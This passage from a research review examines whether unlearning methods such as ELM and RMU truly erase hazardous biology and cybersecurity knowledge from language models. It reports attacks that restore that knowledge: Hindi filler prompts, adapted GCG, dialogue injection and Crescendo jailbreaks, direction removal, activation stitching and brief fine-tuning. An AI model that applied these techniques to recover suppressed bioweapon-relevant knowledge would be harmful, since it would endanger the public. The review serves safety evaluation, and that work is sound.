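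*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) similarly describes unlearning as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that particular inputs set off. The triggers are words from the forget set. But its example is RMU, and the filler had no effect on RMU, so a trigger alone can't explain the difference between the two methods. Perhaps RMU's trigger is harder to dilute with filler.

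*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) offers indirect support from an experiment on fictional authors. A model that had unlearned details about them rarely produced the sentence that would have contained a name. When the researchers supplied the sentence up to the name, the model usually filled in the right one, with a leakage score of about 0.9. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the form of the answer and left the fact largely intact.

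If resemblance to the forget set is what matters, text far from the erased subject should unlock more than text close to it. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, ran what amounts to a test of this on the ELM models that Gandikota and colleagues released. They put solved multiple-choice questions before the real one and varied the subject of the examples:

| Examples placed first | ELM, Zephyr-7B | Original Zephyr-7B | ELM, Llama-3-8B |
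|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 65.9 | 33.2 |
| General biology from MMLU | 55.8 | 63.6 | 39.1 |
| Harmless biology close to the erased subject | 47.1 | 64.2 | 34.3 |
| Other WMDP biology questions | 39.7 | 65.0 | 29.6 |

The choice of examples made little difference for the original Zephyr-7B, though the most relevant ones helped slightly more. For both ELM models, the examples furthest from the erased subject helped most. On the ELM version of Zephyr-7B, they restored 74% of the lost score, about as much as the Hindi filler did. Models trained with the other four methods that Diamant and colleagues tested, including RMU, did not recover in this way. The greater benefit from distant examples may also explain why five solved examples did not work for Jang and colleagues, who drew them from WMDP itself.

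These results count against another explanation, that the prompt makes the model imitate a knowledgeable writer instead of the novice ELM trained it to imitate. A list of correct answers does suggest such a writer, but then correct answers on the erased subject should have been the strongest cue, and they were the weakest. Placeholder text in Hindi also gives no sign that its author knows biology.

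The effect of using Hindi is less clear. Gandikota and colleagues evaluated ELM only in English, so the adapters may handle Hindi tokens poorly. Translating the questions into Hindi left the score below 30%, but a small model may perform poorly in Hindi anyway, and Jang and colleagues don't report the original model's score on the translations. Length may also matter. Tokenizers built mainly for English typically break Hindi into many more tokens, so the Hindi filler may have pushed the question much further from the start of the text than the English filler did. Repeating the test with English filler of the same token length would help separate the effects of language and length.

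Linear probes also recovered the answers more accurately when the filler came first, so the effect, whatever its mechanism, occurs inside the network as well as at the output.

Solved examples also helped the ELM version of Zephyr-7B answer harmless questions. Diamant and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write 100 such questions about biology close to the erased subject. The original Zephyr-7B got 98% of them right and the ELM version only 28%. When other solved questions from the same set came first, the ELM version scored 93%, so it had kept nearly all of this harmless knowledge too. Solved examples did not help the ELM version of Llama-3-8B, which scored 48% without them and 46% with them.

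### Attacks adapted to unlearning

Attacks adapted to a particular method have succeeded where standard ones failed. RMU had resisted ordinary GCG, but Łucki and colleagues used a modified version to raise the biology score of an RMU-trained Zephyr-7B from 29.9% to 53.9%, recovering about 70% of the loss. Standard GCG adds its string after the request, when RMU has already scrambled the activations. The modified attack puts the string before the request and optimises it to keep the model from detecting that the subject is hazardous. Łucki and colleagues warn that methods that work by adding noise can do misleadingly well on ordinary GCG tests.

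Diamant and colleagues used this adapted GCG on ELM, along with two conversational attacks that need only prompt access. Dialogue injection places the question after an invented exchange in which the model has already agreed to help. Crescendo approaches the subject gradually over several turns. They scored all three attacks on the ordinary multiple-choice questions:

| WMDP biology | ELM, Zephyr-7B | ELM, Llama-3-8B | RMU, Zephyr-7B |
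|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 26.6 | 33.2 | 31.7 |
| Adapted GCG | 49.3 | 49.1 | 36.4 |
| Dialogue injection | 45.8 | 25.9 | 30.9 |
| Crescendo | 54.1 | 25.0 | 26.1 |
| Original model | 65.9 | 69.1 | 65.9 |

Adapted GCG recovered 58% of the lost score on Zephyr-7B and 44% on Llama-3-8B. The attack can probably recover more than this. Against the same released RMU model, Diamant and colleagues got only 36.4%, while Łucki and colleagues had got 53.9%, so results seem to vary a lot with how the search is run. In *Model Tampering Attacks*, the best prompt attack on ELM also achieved less, raising the biology score from 24% to 38%.

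Crescendo did even better than GCG on Zephyr-7B trained with ELM, recovering 70% of the lost score without access to the weights. The persuasion itself may have contributed little, because both conversational attacks put a lot of other text before the question, and irrelevant prose and solved biology questions had much the same effect on this model. Comparing each attack with a neutral conversation of the same length would help settle this.

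On Llama-3-8B, the conversational attacks left ELM's score at or near guessing level, below its score with no attack. The scripted dialogue may have confused the model so much that it could no longer answer multiple-choice questions, so the low scores don't necessarily show robustness. Diamant and colleagues give no scores for the original model under the same dialogues. Hindi filler had worked well on an ELM version of Llama-3-8B, so prompts could still bring back its knowledge.

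Adversarial prompts raise cybersecurity scores much less. The best attack raised ELM's score from 29.3% to 34.9% on Zephyr-7B and from 30.2% to 32.8% on Llama-3-8B. The original models scored only 41.8% and 44.4%, so there was less to recover. Still, nobody has shown a prompt that restores most of ELM's lost cybersecurity score.

It is also uncertain how much a recovered test score would help an attacker who wants a written explanation. Jang and colleagues and Diamant and colleagues scored only which answer letter the model chose. Łucki and colleagues examined the RMU model's output under their adapted attack and found that some strings restored fluent conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. The strings that restored the highest test scores didn't necessarily restore fluent writing.

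A more aggressive search has sharply raised accuracy against some other unlearning methods. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write thousands of prompts for each question, keep the most successful and rewrite them. It tested six unlearning methods, each applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 100 WMDP biology questions. The models answered 21% to 32% of the questions correctly when asked plainly, and 31% to 93% when given the prompts from the search. ELM was not among the six methods, but UNDIAL, which also trains a model to match an edited version of its own predictions, was, and its accuracy rose from 26% to 85%.

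Those figures are hard to interpret as recovered knowledge. Rybak and colleagues counted a question as answered if any of up to 4,220 prompts produced the right letter, and the model writing the prompts could see the correct answer. With four options and that many attempts, even a model that knew no biology would often produce the right letter. For one of the six methods, sampling up to 1,000 replies to each question, with no feedback between attempts, raised the success rate from 32% to 66%. The attacks on ELM are more convincing because Jang and colleagues used the same filler for every question, and it contained no hint of any answer.

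## Can the knowledge be read or switched back on inside the network?

Someone with a copy of the weights can read and alter the internal activations directly, without having to find the right prompt. With ELM, the activations seem to contain almost no answers when the question is given alone, but they do contain them when filler text comes first. Altering the activations restores part of the lost score, though less easily than with RMU.

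Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Most of the tests below read or change the residual stream.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For WMDP, they run the model on a question, record the activations h at one layer, and fit a classifier that predicts the correct letter k:

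P(k) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) ÷ Σ_j exp(w_j · h + b_j)

Training adjusts only the four vectors w and the four numbers b, and the model stays frozen. If the probe then scores well above 25% on new questions, the activations at that layer contain the answer in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. The questions must be new because the probe could otherwise score well by memorising the 1,273 biology questions. Zephyr-7B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, which gives the probe over 16,000 adjustable numbers.

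Gandikota and colleagues trained probes across the layers of Zephyr-7B. After ELM or RMU, the probes scored near chance throughout the network for both biology and cybersecurity. After RepNoise, the probes could still recover some answers, especially in cybersecurity.

The same experiments measured the norm of the activations (the length of the vector h) on forget-set text. Both ELM and RMU made the norm abnormal in the early layers. It returned to normal in the middle layers with ELM but stayed abnormal through the rest of the network with RMU. Gandikota and colleagues infer that ELM changes how the model first processes the subject but leaves later text prediction intact. They suggest that RMU's lasting disturbance garbles the model's writing.

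This is plausible, since later layers can't easily cancel RMU's very large vector. But a normal activation norm is weak evidence about whether the model still has the knowledge. Vectors of the same length can point in completely different directions, and a model that had lost a fact would also produce activations of normal length.

Jang and colleagues repeated the probing on Zephyr-7B with and without their Hindi filler. With the filler in front, probes read the answers from the ELM model with high accuracy. The probes found nothing useful in the RMU model, with or without the filler.

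The ELM model had the same weights in both runs, so the probes' failure on plain questions can't have been due to missing knowledge. A null result shows only that, on those inputs, the model did not produce the answer in a form the probe could read. Jang and colleagues describe ELM as suppressing knowledge at the output, but the probe results suggest that the suppression starts earlier in the network. If only the output were affected, a probe should find the answer in the middle layers even without filler.

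Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tried two kinds of probe on the released models:

| Model | Probe for the correct letter | Probe for whether an option is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 67% | 63% |
| ELM | 32% | 51% |
| RMU | 33% | 48% |
| SimNPO | 53% | 59% |

SimNPO trains the whole network to make forget-set text less probable. Letter probes trained on shuffled answers scored 23% to 28%.

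The letter probe roughly confirms Gandikota and colleagues' result. The second probe's 51% is only weak evidence that the ELM model still has the biology knowledge, because always picking the longest option scores 46%, and a probe that judges each option separately could easily learn to favour long ones.

Probes can succeed even on a model that never had the knowledge. *An Illusion of Unlearning* (2026) trained probes on classifiers that had unlearned an entire class of examples. The probes still recognised the forgotten class, but so did probes on a model that had never trained on it. Presumably, features learned from other classes were enough to tell this one apart, and the probe learned the rest from its own training labels.

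### The logit lens

The logit lens reads activations without training a classifier. A language model normally multiplies its final activations by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token. The lens applies that matrix to an earlier layer's activations, as if the network had stopped there. On WMDP, researchers compare the resulting scores for the answer choices A, B, C and D.

Łucki and colleagues used the lens to compare three protected versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the released RMU model. The second was their refusal-trained control. To train it, they had used GPT-4 to turn the forget-set documents into questions, and had paired each question with one of 80 stock refusals as the preferred reply. They trained the third with negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes the correct answers less probable without supplying a preferred reply.

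In the original model, correct answers became readable at layer 19 of 32. At its best layer, the lens scored 66.2% on biology questions for the original model, 48.2% for the refusal-trained model, 38.6% for the NPO model and 31.8% for the RMU model. The refusal-trained model scored only 27.9% at its output, so it often formed the right answer partway through but didn't give it. The lens could read almost nothing at any layer of the RMU model, so RMU seemed to have removed far more knowledge than refusal training had, but Łucki and colleagues' next test reversed that ranking.

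### Direction removal

Direction removal comes from research on refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction, a fixed pattern across the thousands of numbers in a model's activations. When they deleted that pattern, the models stopped refusing.

To look for a similar direction in an unlearned model, researchers run it and the original on the same hazardous text and take the difference between their average activations:

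r = average of h in the unlearned model − average of h in the original

They then scale r to length 1, which gives r̂, and subtract the part of every activation vector that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

In two dimensions, for example, if h is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The removal deletes the component along r̂ and leaves the rest unchanged.

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, noticed that RMU caused a sharp bump in the activation norm at layer 8 on hazardous text. They concluded that RMU mostly works by flooding the residual stream with "junk". Removing the junk direction made the model mostly coherent again and restored much, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge. They suspected that RMU also had a deeper effect that kept the rest from returning.

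Łucki and colleagues removed a separate direction at each layer instead of one direction everywhere. This restored the RMU model's score completely, so the remaining loss that Arditi and Chughtai had seen came from the limits of their intervention. With a single direction, the biology score reached only 54.2%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. The table gives results with a direction for each layer.

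| Protection on Zephyr-7B | Biology before | Biology after removal | Share recovered | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 64.7 | 101% | 57.1 → 57.3 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 45.1 | 45% | 52.1 → 45.6 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 50.7 | 62% | 49.7 → 46.7 |

This is strong evidence that RMU suppresses knowledge without removing it. The intervention used the same few directions for every question, and these could not have contained the answers to 1,273 biology questions. The answers must have come from the RMU model's own weights, even though neither the probes nor the logit lens had detected them.

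The attacker needs the original model to calculate the directions, and anyone who has the original has no reason to attack the unlearned copy. This matters for judging how practical the attack is, but it doesn't affect what the test shows about the weights. Łucki and colleagues also developed a version that doesn't use the original model.

The lower NPO score is harder to interpret, because NPO may have removed more knowledge or its suppression may not lie along one direction per layer. The same team restored the NPO model's full biology score by fine-tuning it on retain-set text, which favours the second explanation. A model can therefore still have knowledge that direction removal does not recover. Removing the directions also lowered the NPO model's MMLU score by 6.5 points, so they evidently served other functions too.

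The team also tried deleting weights that mattered on the forget set but not for general ability, removing between 0.9% and 2.4% of each model's weights. The biology score rose to 54.0% for RMU, 50.4% for refusal training and 40.4% for NPO, which again held up best.

A later LessWrong post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, tested whether ordinary refusal was masking knowledge in unlearned models. It covered six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, none trained with ELM. The post could cleanly isolate a refusal direction in only one, a variant of RMU. Removing that direction cut the refusal rate from 98% to zero but did not raise the biology score, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Removing a direction calculated from forget-set text recovered 61% of the same model's lost score. In that model, at least, refusal and unlearning depend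 on different mechanisms.

The post also covers explanations that two RMU-type models wrote after forget-set directions had been removed. The author read explanations for answers that had changed, and only 40% to 47% supported the correct choice. The others contradicted it or were unrelated to it. Among questions the models had answered correctly all along, 60% to 63% of the explanations made sense, so the unlearned models themselves accounted for much of the incoherence. The samples were small, but they suggest that a restored multiple-choice score overstates how much usable knowledge has returned.

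### Removing a direction from ELM

Łucki and colleagues did not test ELM, but Sharma and Trivedi tried a limited form of direction removal on the released ELM version of Zephyr-7B. They calculated the direction from the unlearned model alone, subtracting its average activation on MMLU questions from its average on WMDP biology questions. They removed this direction at one layer and tested the model on 891 other biology questions.

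ELM's score rose from 24.1% to 39.4%. With a random vector of the same size, it scored 22.7%, so the rise wasn't just an effect of disturbing the model. The original model scored 65.0% on the full set of questions, so ELM recovered about 37% of the gap between its starting score and the original's. The same procedure raised RMU's score from 31.0% to 48.9%, closing about 53% of its gap. Neither model's MMLU score fell.

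The ELM result is too large to be chance, since random variation with 891 questions is typically under two points. But 39.4% is below the score from always choosing the longest option, so removing the direction might have restored some test-taking habits and very little knowledge of biology. Scoring the model only on questions that can't be answered with such shortcuts would help show how much biology knowledge returned.

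Hindi filler recovered about twice as large a share on this model, so the direction that Sharma and Trivedi removed accounts for at most part of the suppression. They reported only this one direction for ELM, whereas for RMU they also added back the average difference between the original and unlearned activations, which raised the score to 55.2%. They also did not remove a separate direction at each layer, the method that fully restored RMU for Łucki and colleagues. The 37% is therefore better read as a lower limit on how much of ELM's score direction removal can recover.

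### Activation stitching

The main experiment in Sharma and Trivedi's paper replaces the activations altogether. They run the original model, called the donor, and the unlearned model, called the receiver, on the same question. At a chosen layer, they overwrite the receiver's activations at every token with the donor's, and the receiver's remaining layers finish the job. If *l* is the chosen layer, this is the same as building a hybrid network:

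layers 1 to *l* from the original model, then layers *l* + 1 to 32 from the unlearned model

For RMU and ELM, stitching tests which of the edited layers suppress the knowledge. Counting from 1, RMU changed layers 6 to 8 and ELM changed layers 5 to 8. A stitch at layer 8 must restore either model completely, because every later layer is identical to the original's. Only stitches that leave some edited layers running are informative.

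RMU recovered most of its lost biology score when a stitch at layer 6 replaced only the first of its three edited layers. The score rose from 30.6% to 63.2%, close to the original model's 65.0%, so the two edited layers still running hardly lowered it. ELM recovered more gradually. A stitch at layer 6 replaced two of its four edited layers and restored about half of the lost score. Replacing three brought the score to 62.5%.

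Sharma and Trivedi also swapped blocks of layers between the models:

| Change | Biology score |
|---|---|
| RMU model with its original layer 6 restored | 63% |
| RMU model with its original layer 7 restored | 62% |
| RMU model with its original layer 8 restored | 47% |
| ELM model with its original layers 6 and 7 restored | 60% |
| ELM model with its original layers 7 and 8 restored | 64% |
| Original model with any one ELM layer inserted | 62–65% |
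| Original model with ELM layers 6 to 8 inserted | 24% |

Inserting any single ELM layer into the original model doesn't lower its score much, but inserting layers 6 to 8 together lowers it to chance. Layer 5 seems to contribute little, because inserting it as well lowers the score no further. The later edited layers matter most, since restoring the original layers 7 and 8 recovers nearly all of the lost score, while restoring layers 5 and 6 recovers only about half.

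Sharma and Trivedi call ELM more robust than RMU on this test. ELM does resist the stitching attack better, but that doesn't mean it removed more knowledge. Recovery would be equally gradual whether ELM removed the knowledge across several layers or only suppressed it there.

They also warn that stitching can't show by itself that the unlearned model kept the knowledge, because the donor may supply it. This limitation is serious because earlier research located much of a model's factual knowledge in early and middle layers, which the stitch replaces. Even if ELM had deleted facts from layers 5 to 8, putting the original layers back would restore those facts.

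To test where the answers came from, Sharma and Trivedi gave the donor the same question with its options in a different order. The stitched ELM model chose the letter that was correct in the donor's version 62.5% of the time, and the letter correct in its own version 12.0% of the time. They conclude that the donor's activations carry the answer, but the control doesn't quite establish that. A full stitch overwrites everything the receiver has computed about the question, so the receiver can only respond to the donor's version, whether the donor's activations carry the answer or just the wording.

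In another control, Sharma and Trivedi stitched only the last token or the last five, and ELM's score stayed at 24%. This partial stitch should have raised the score if the original model had already computed the answer by layer 7 and stored it at the end of the question. Łucki and colleagues' logit-lens result, in which answers became readable only at layer 19, also suggests that the donor has not computed an answer letter by then. The donor more likely supplies an intact representation of the question, perhaps along with facts about the terms in it. ELM's edit apparently acts on the question's tokens well before the model computes an answer letter.

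### Measuring how deep unlearning goes

Stitching puts the original model's activations into the unlearned one. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, instead insert the unlearned model's activations into the original and check whether the original can still produce the unlearned fact. If it can, those activations must still support the fact, even if the unlearned model no longer produces it.

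Their measure, the Unlearning Depth Score, needs a third model that never saw the forget set. For each fact and layer, they first insert the activations of that ignorant model and record how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Call this drop Δ₁. They then insert the unlearned model's activations and record the drop Δ₂. The score for one layer is

erasure = Δ₂ ÷ Δ₁, limited to the range 0 to 1

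A value of 1 means that the unlearned model's activations are as unhelpful as those of a model that never knew the fact, and 0 means that they are as helpful as the original model's. The measure ignores layers where Δ₁ is negligible and averages the rest, giving more weight to layers with a larger Δ₁. If a layer's Δ₁ is 1.30 and its Δ₂ is 0.30, for example, unlearning has erased about 23% of what it could have at that layer.

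Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on facts about fictional authors, using 150 unlearned versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The methods included RMU, NPO, SimNPO and several that train the model to say "I don't know" or give an alternative answer. The study did not include ELM or WMDP.

The depth score was more reliable than any of 19 other measures, including the logit lens, at separating models that had trained on the forgotten facts from models that had not. The lens can overstate erasure. For one fact, in a model that had learned to give "I don't know" answers, the lens showed complete erasure across most of the middle layers and an overall value of 0.80, while the depth score was 0.21. Unlearning had changed the activations enough that the lens's fixed matrix could no longer decode them, but the original model's later layers could. This weakness applies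 less to ELM's near-chance probe results, because a trained probe can adapt to a changed representation, but only if a linear classifier can still read the answer from it.

Training a model to give ignorant replies did not reliably affect the knowledge inside the network. In one model that learned to say "I don't know", yes-or-no facts scored 0.62, while names, book titles and other facts scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" can deny a yes-or-no answer but has no connection to a person's name, so for facts like names the training changes only the output. ELM differs because it alters the probabilities of the technical terms themselves.

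UNDIAL, the closest of the eight methods to ELM, scored 0.87 in the configuration that Lee and colleagues selected for their ranking, above the 0.77 threshold that best separated models with and without the knowledge. But Rybak and colleagues' prompt search got many correct answers from an UNDIAL model on WMDP, even if some came from repeated guessing. The studies used different settings and subject matter, so a high score on fictional authors may be weak evidence about hazardous biology.

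Nobody has a version of Zephyr-7B that never saw virology, so the full score is not available for ELM. Lee and colleagues found that Δ₂ alone ranks models almost identically to the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.994. Calculating Δ₂ takes only the original and unlearned models, so researchers could use it to compare ELM with RMU. They would also need to test with filler text, because patching, like probing, examines only what a model computes for a particular input. An ELM model might seem deeply unlearned on a plain question but much less so after a few paragraphs of unrelated Hindi.

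### Whether ELM has a single switch

RMU's training objective pushes the model's activations toward a shared random vector. This creates something close to a switch, because removing the resulting direction at each layer undoes the damage. ELM's objective does not specify any internal change.

There may be no simple switch that turns the knowledge back on, even though ELM uses low-rank adapters. Each rank-4 adapter can change its weight matrix's output along only four directions, but ELM adapts several matrices in each of four layers, and some of their outputs pass through nonlinear functions before reaching the residual stream. The combined change can therefore vary from token to token and need not lie along a few fixed directions.

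The results so far are evidence against a single switch in any one layer. Removing one direction recovered about 37% of the lost biology score, and no single ELM layer suppressed the original model. Layers 6 to 8 seem to produce the effect together.

But the same Hindi filler restored most of the score across a thousand questions, so these layers probably respond to a shared cue. If that cue is resemblance to the forget set, a single trigger would activate the several parts of the suppression.

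A direct test would be to average the difference between the ELM model's activations with and without filler, then add that average to its activations while it answers plain questions. If adding this fixed vector raised the score to around 57%, as the filler does, ELM would have a single switch after all, which an attacker could find without the original model. If not, the filler's effect would have to depend on the individual question or on several layers changing at once.

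## How quickly does fine-tuning on the erased subject bring it back?

Fine-tuning can undo ELM within a few dozen training steps, each of which updates the model's weights using a small batch of examples. ELM's developers recovered only about a third of the lost biology score with this attack, but later tests recovered all of it.

Fine-tuning attacks require access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. Most of them train the model on the erased subject, so a high score afterwards is evidence of old knowledge only if the model could not have learned that much from the training data.

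### The first attack, on Zephyr-7B

Gandikota and colleagues took the ELM version of Zephyr-7B and trained it to predict the next token in the forget set. The biology score rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, and the cybersecurity score from 27.2% to 29.4%. The original model had scored 64.4% and 44.3%, so the shares recovered are

biology: (42.2 − 29.7) ÷ (64.4 − 29.7) = 12.5 ÷ 34.7 ≈ 36%

cybersecurity: (29.4 − 27.2) ÷ (44.3 − 27.2) = 2.2 ÷ 17.1 ≈ 13%

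The cybersecurity score barely recovered. It rose by 2.2 points, which could be mostly noise, since chance typically moves a score on 1,987 questions by about one point. The biology rise is too large to be mostly noise, but the resulting score of 42.2% is still below what always choosing the longest option would score.

Gandikota and colleagues conclude that retraining can bring the erased knowledge back, "but it is harder". It isn't clear what it is harder than, because they report no fine-tuning attack on the original model or on RMU or RepNoise, the methods they compare with ELM elsewhere in the paper. They also don't give the number of steps or the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Without those details, we can't tell whether ELM resisted the attack or the attack stopped too soon.

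The second reading is more likely, because Hindi filler alone raised an ELM version of Zephyr-7B well above 42%. With reasonable settings, fine-tuning on thousands of relevant documents should do at least as well.

### Eight methods under eleven attacks

Che and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Its 15 authors include Gandikota, the first author of the ELM paper, so the team had no reason to make ELM look bad.

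They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 1,600 passages from the biology forget set and up to 1,600 passages of Wikipedia text as the retain set. For each method, they saved eight versions of the model at even intervals during training. With a public release of TAR, the method designed to resist tampering, they had 65 models in total.

They then attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and included GCG, BEAST and a handwritten introduction. The other six tampered with the model itself. Two added a learned disturbance to its activations, one deleted 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it in different ways. Each attack had to work on all questions at once. Otherwise, the search can find a separate string for each question that simply pushes the model towards the correct letter, which inflates many attack results.

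To rank the methods before any attack, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP biology − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP biology − 25)

General ability is a weighted average, with half from the chat test MT-Bench and a quarter each from MMLU and AGIEval, a collection of exam questions. A score of 1 means that the model scores at chance on the erased subject and has lost no general ability. ELM lowered the biology score by 46 points, from 70% to 24%, and general ability by about 3 points, so its unlearning score is (46 − 3) ÷ 45, or about 0.95. Only Representation Rerouting scored higher, by 0.01.

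The table shows the best version of each method. Gradient Difference trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. RMU + LAT adds adversarial perturbations to the activations during RMU training. The recovered shares are calculated using the untreated model's 70% as the original score.

| Method | WMDP biology | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Share recovered by tampering | MT-Bench, out of 10 | Unlearning score |
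|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 70 | 75 | 71 | – | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91% | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 102% | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 85% | 7.8 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70% | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 88% | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 84% | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| Gradient Difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93% | 1.3 | 0.17 |
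| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19% | 1.2 | 0.09 |

Of all the methods, ELM had the lowest biology score before the attacks and the highest, 71%, after them. The untreated model also scored 71% under the tampering attack that worked best on it. By this test, an attacker with the weights would be no worse off with the ELM model than with the one Meta released.

RMU kept more of its effect than ELM did after fine-tuning, but less when a single direction was removed from each model. ELM's suppression seems harder to remove by editing a few activations but easier to train away. However, the two tests used different base models, and RMU's lower score after fine-tuning could partly reflect damage from RMU itself, which had lowered the model's chat rating by a full point.

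Only TAR resisted fine-tuning, but its chat rating was 1.2, barely above the minimum of 1, so Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found a similar pattern in 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU model regained about 27 points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, under a modest fine-tuning attack. Models whose behaviour had shifted broadly regained little because they had already collapsed. But fine-tuning can still restore knowledge to a badly damaged model. Gradient Difference also left a model that could hardly write, and fine-tuning brought its biology score back to 67%.

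### The sixteen-step result

Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning are enough to undo state-of-the-art unlearning. The model could regain more than 30 points after every unlearning method that left it usable.

They tried nine fine-tuning runs on each method's best model. Four used text from the biology forget set, four used harmless biology, and one used general Wikipedia text. Two of the forget-set runs changed every weight, and the other two trained a low-rank adapter. Each run used either 64 or 400 passages of at most 512 tokens.

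The paper describes all nine runs as taking no more than 16 steps and 128 examples, but its list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 passages. The larger claim that brief fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back still holds, because a single step on harmless biology raised scores for six of the eight methods by more than 25 points.

The small amounts of training data show that the attacks mostly recovered knowledge the models already had. Sixty-four passages of 512 tokens contain about 33,000 tokens, or roughly 25,000 English words. ELM's rise from 24% to 71% corresponds to about 600 more correct answers. To teach the model these answers, each passage would have had to contain nine or ten of them on average. Even with 400 passages, each would have needed to contain about 1.5, and Che and colleagues did not choose the passages to match the questions. The harmless text could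 have taught the model even less.

Fine-tuning also took much less computation than searching for prompts. Each fine-tuning attack took up to about 16 forward and backward passes through the model by the paper's count, while GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes. Yet the best prompt attack recovered less than a third of ELM's lost score.

Che and colleagues therefore suggest using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might do. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two main fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 models as a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of Che's team had never seen. The estimate is useful for ELM, for example, because the five prompt attacks missed its weakness to Hindi filler, while the 71% from tampering is well above any result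 with the filler.

A restored WMDP score is a less reliable guide to performance on other biology tests. The Institute also ran an unpublished evaluation of hazardous biology on these models, and its results correlated with WMDP scores at 0.64. After Che and colleagues accounted for this correlation, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP poorly predicted performance on the other test. So although the fine-tuned ELM model can pass the multiple-choice test again, this doesn't establish that every related ability returned.

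### Counting the steps to 60%

A step count means little without the learning rate, because a higher rate usually changes the model more at each step. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about ten protected models at five learning rates and counted the steps until each passed 60% on WMDP biology.

They used models that other teams had already released, including those of Che and colleagues. The attack data were the benchmark's own questions and answers, 1,020 for training and 255 held back for testing. Each run updated all the weights and lasted at most 510 steps, or three passes through the questions. It stopped early if the model passed 60%, or if its perplexity on ordinary text doubled, a sign that the attack was damaging the model. The five learning rates cover the usable range, since no model passed 60% in the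 time allowed at lower rates and training broke down at higher ones.

The table gives the average number of steps over three runs for some of the models. "No" means the model had not passed 60% after 510 steps.

| Model | Starting score | Lowest rate | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated Llama | 48.2 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
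| Representation Rerouting | 25.1 | 300 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9 | No | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2 | No | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | 29.0 | No | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| Model trained on filtered data | 40.8 | – | – | – | No | 126 |

ELM was the fastest of the unlearning methods to recover, or tied for fastest, at every learning rate. At most rates it led RMU by only a few steps, which is too small a gap to matter because the step counts come in increments of ten and vary from run to run. For example, a repeat of the ELM runs at the highest rate took 33 steps on average instead of 20. The difference is clear at the lowest rate, where ELM passed 60% after 120 steps, while RMU had reached only 55.8% after 510 and TAR was still at 30.7%.

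How well TAR holds up also depends on how long the attack lasts. Che and colleagues trained their version against a simulated 16-step attack, and it then withstood a set of mostly short attacks. Rosati and colleagues broke TAR at four of the five learning rates they tried, but needed at least 66 steps to do so.

### What the 60% threshold measures

The untreated model also had to learn something to pass 60%, since it started at 48.2%. That starting score is oddly low, because Che and colleagues measured 70% for untreated Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same benchmark. Rosati and colleagues aren't consistent about whether their base model was that one or its successor, Llama 3.1, but this is unlikely to account for a gap of over 20 points. The choice of test questions is also unlikely to explain it, since chance typically moves a score on 255 questions by about three points. The most likely explanation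 is that Rosati and colleagues presented or scored the questions differently, in a way that made the test harder for a model that hadn't been trained on it.

If so, part of every model's rise to 60% comes from learning how to take this particular test. The usual formula for the recovered share doesn't make sense here. It implies that ELM would have recovered (60 − 20.4) ÷ (48.2 − 20.4), or 142%, when it reached 60%, but that wouldn't mean it had more knowledge of biology than the original model.

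The threshold measures how long an attacker has to wait for a model that does well on the test. The delay compared with the untreated model is more useful. For ELM, this delay was 27 steps at the lowest learning rate and between 3 and 10 steps at the others. Rosati and colleagues trained on six questions per step, so the attacker needed at most about 160 more training examples for ELM than for the untreated model.

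The threshold doesn't measure how far a model would eventually have recovered, because training stops soon after 60%. It also treats near misses as failures. At the lowest rate, RMU reached 55.8% and TAR reached 30.7%, so neither passed, although RMU had recovered most of what it lost.

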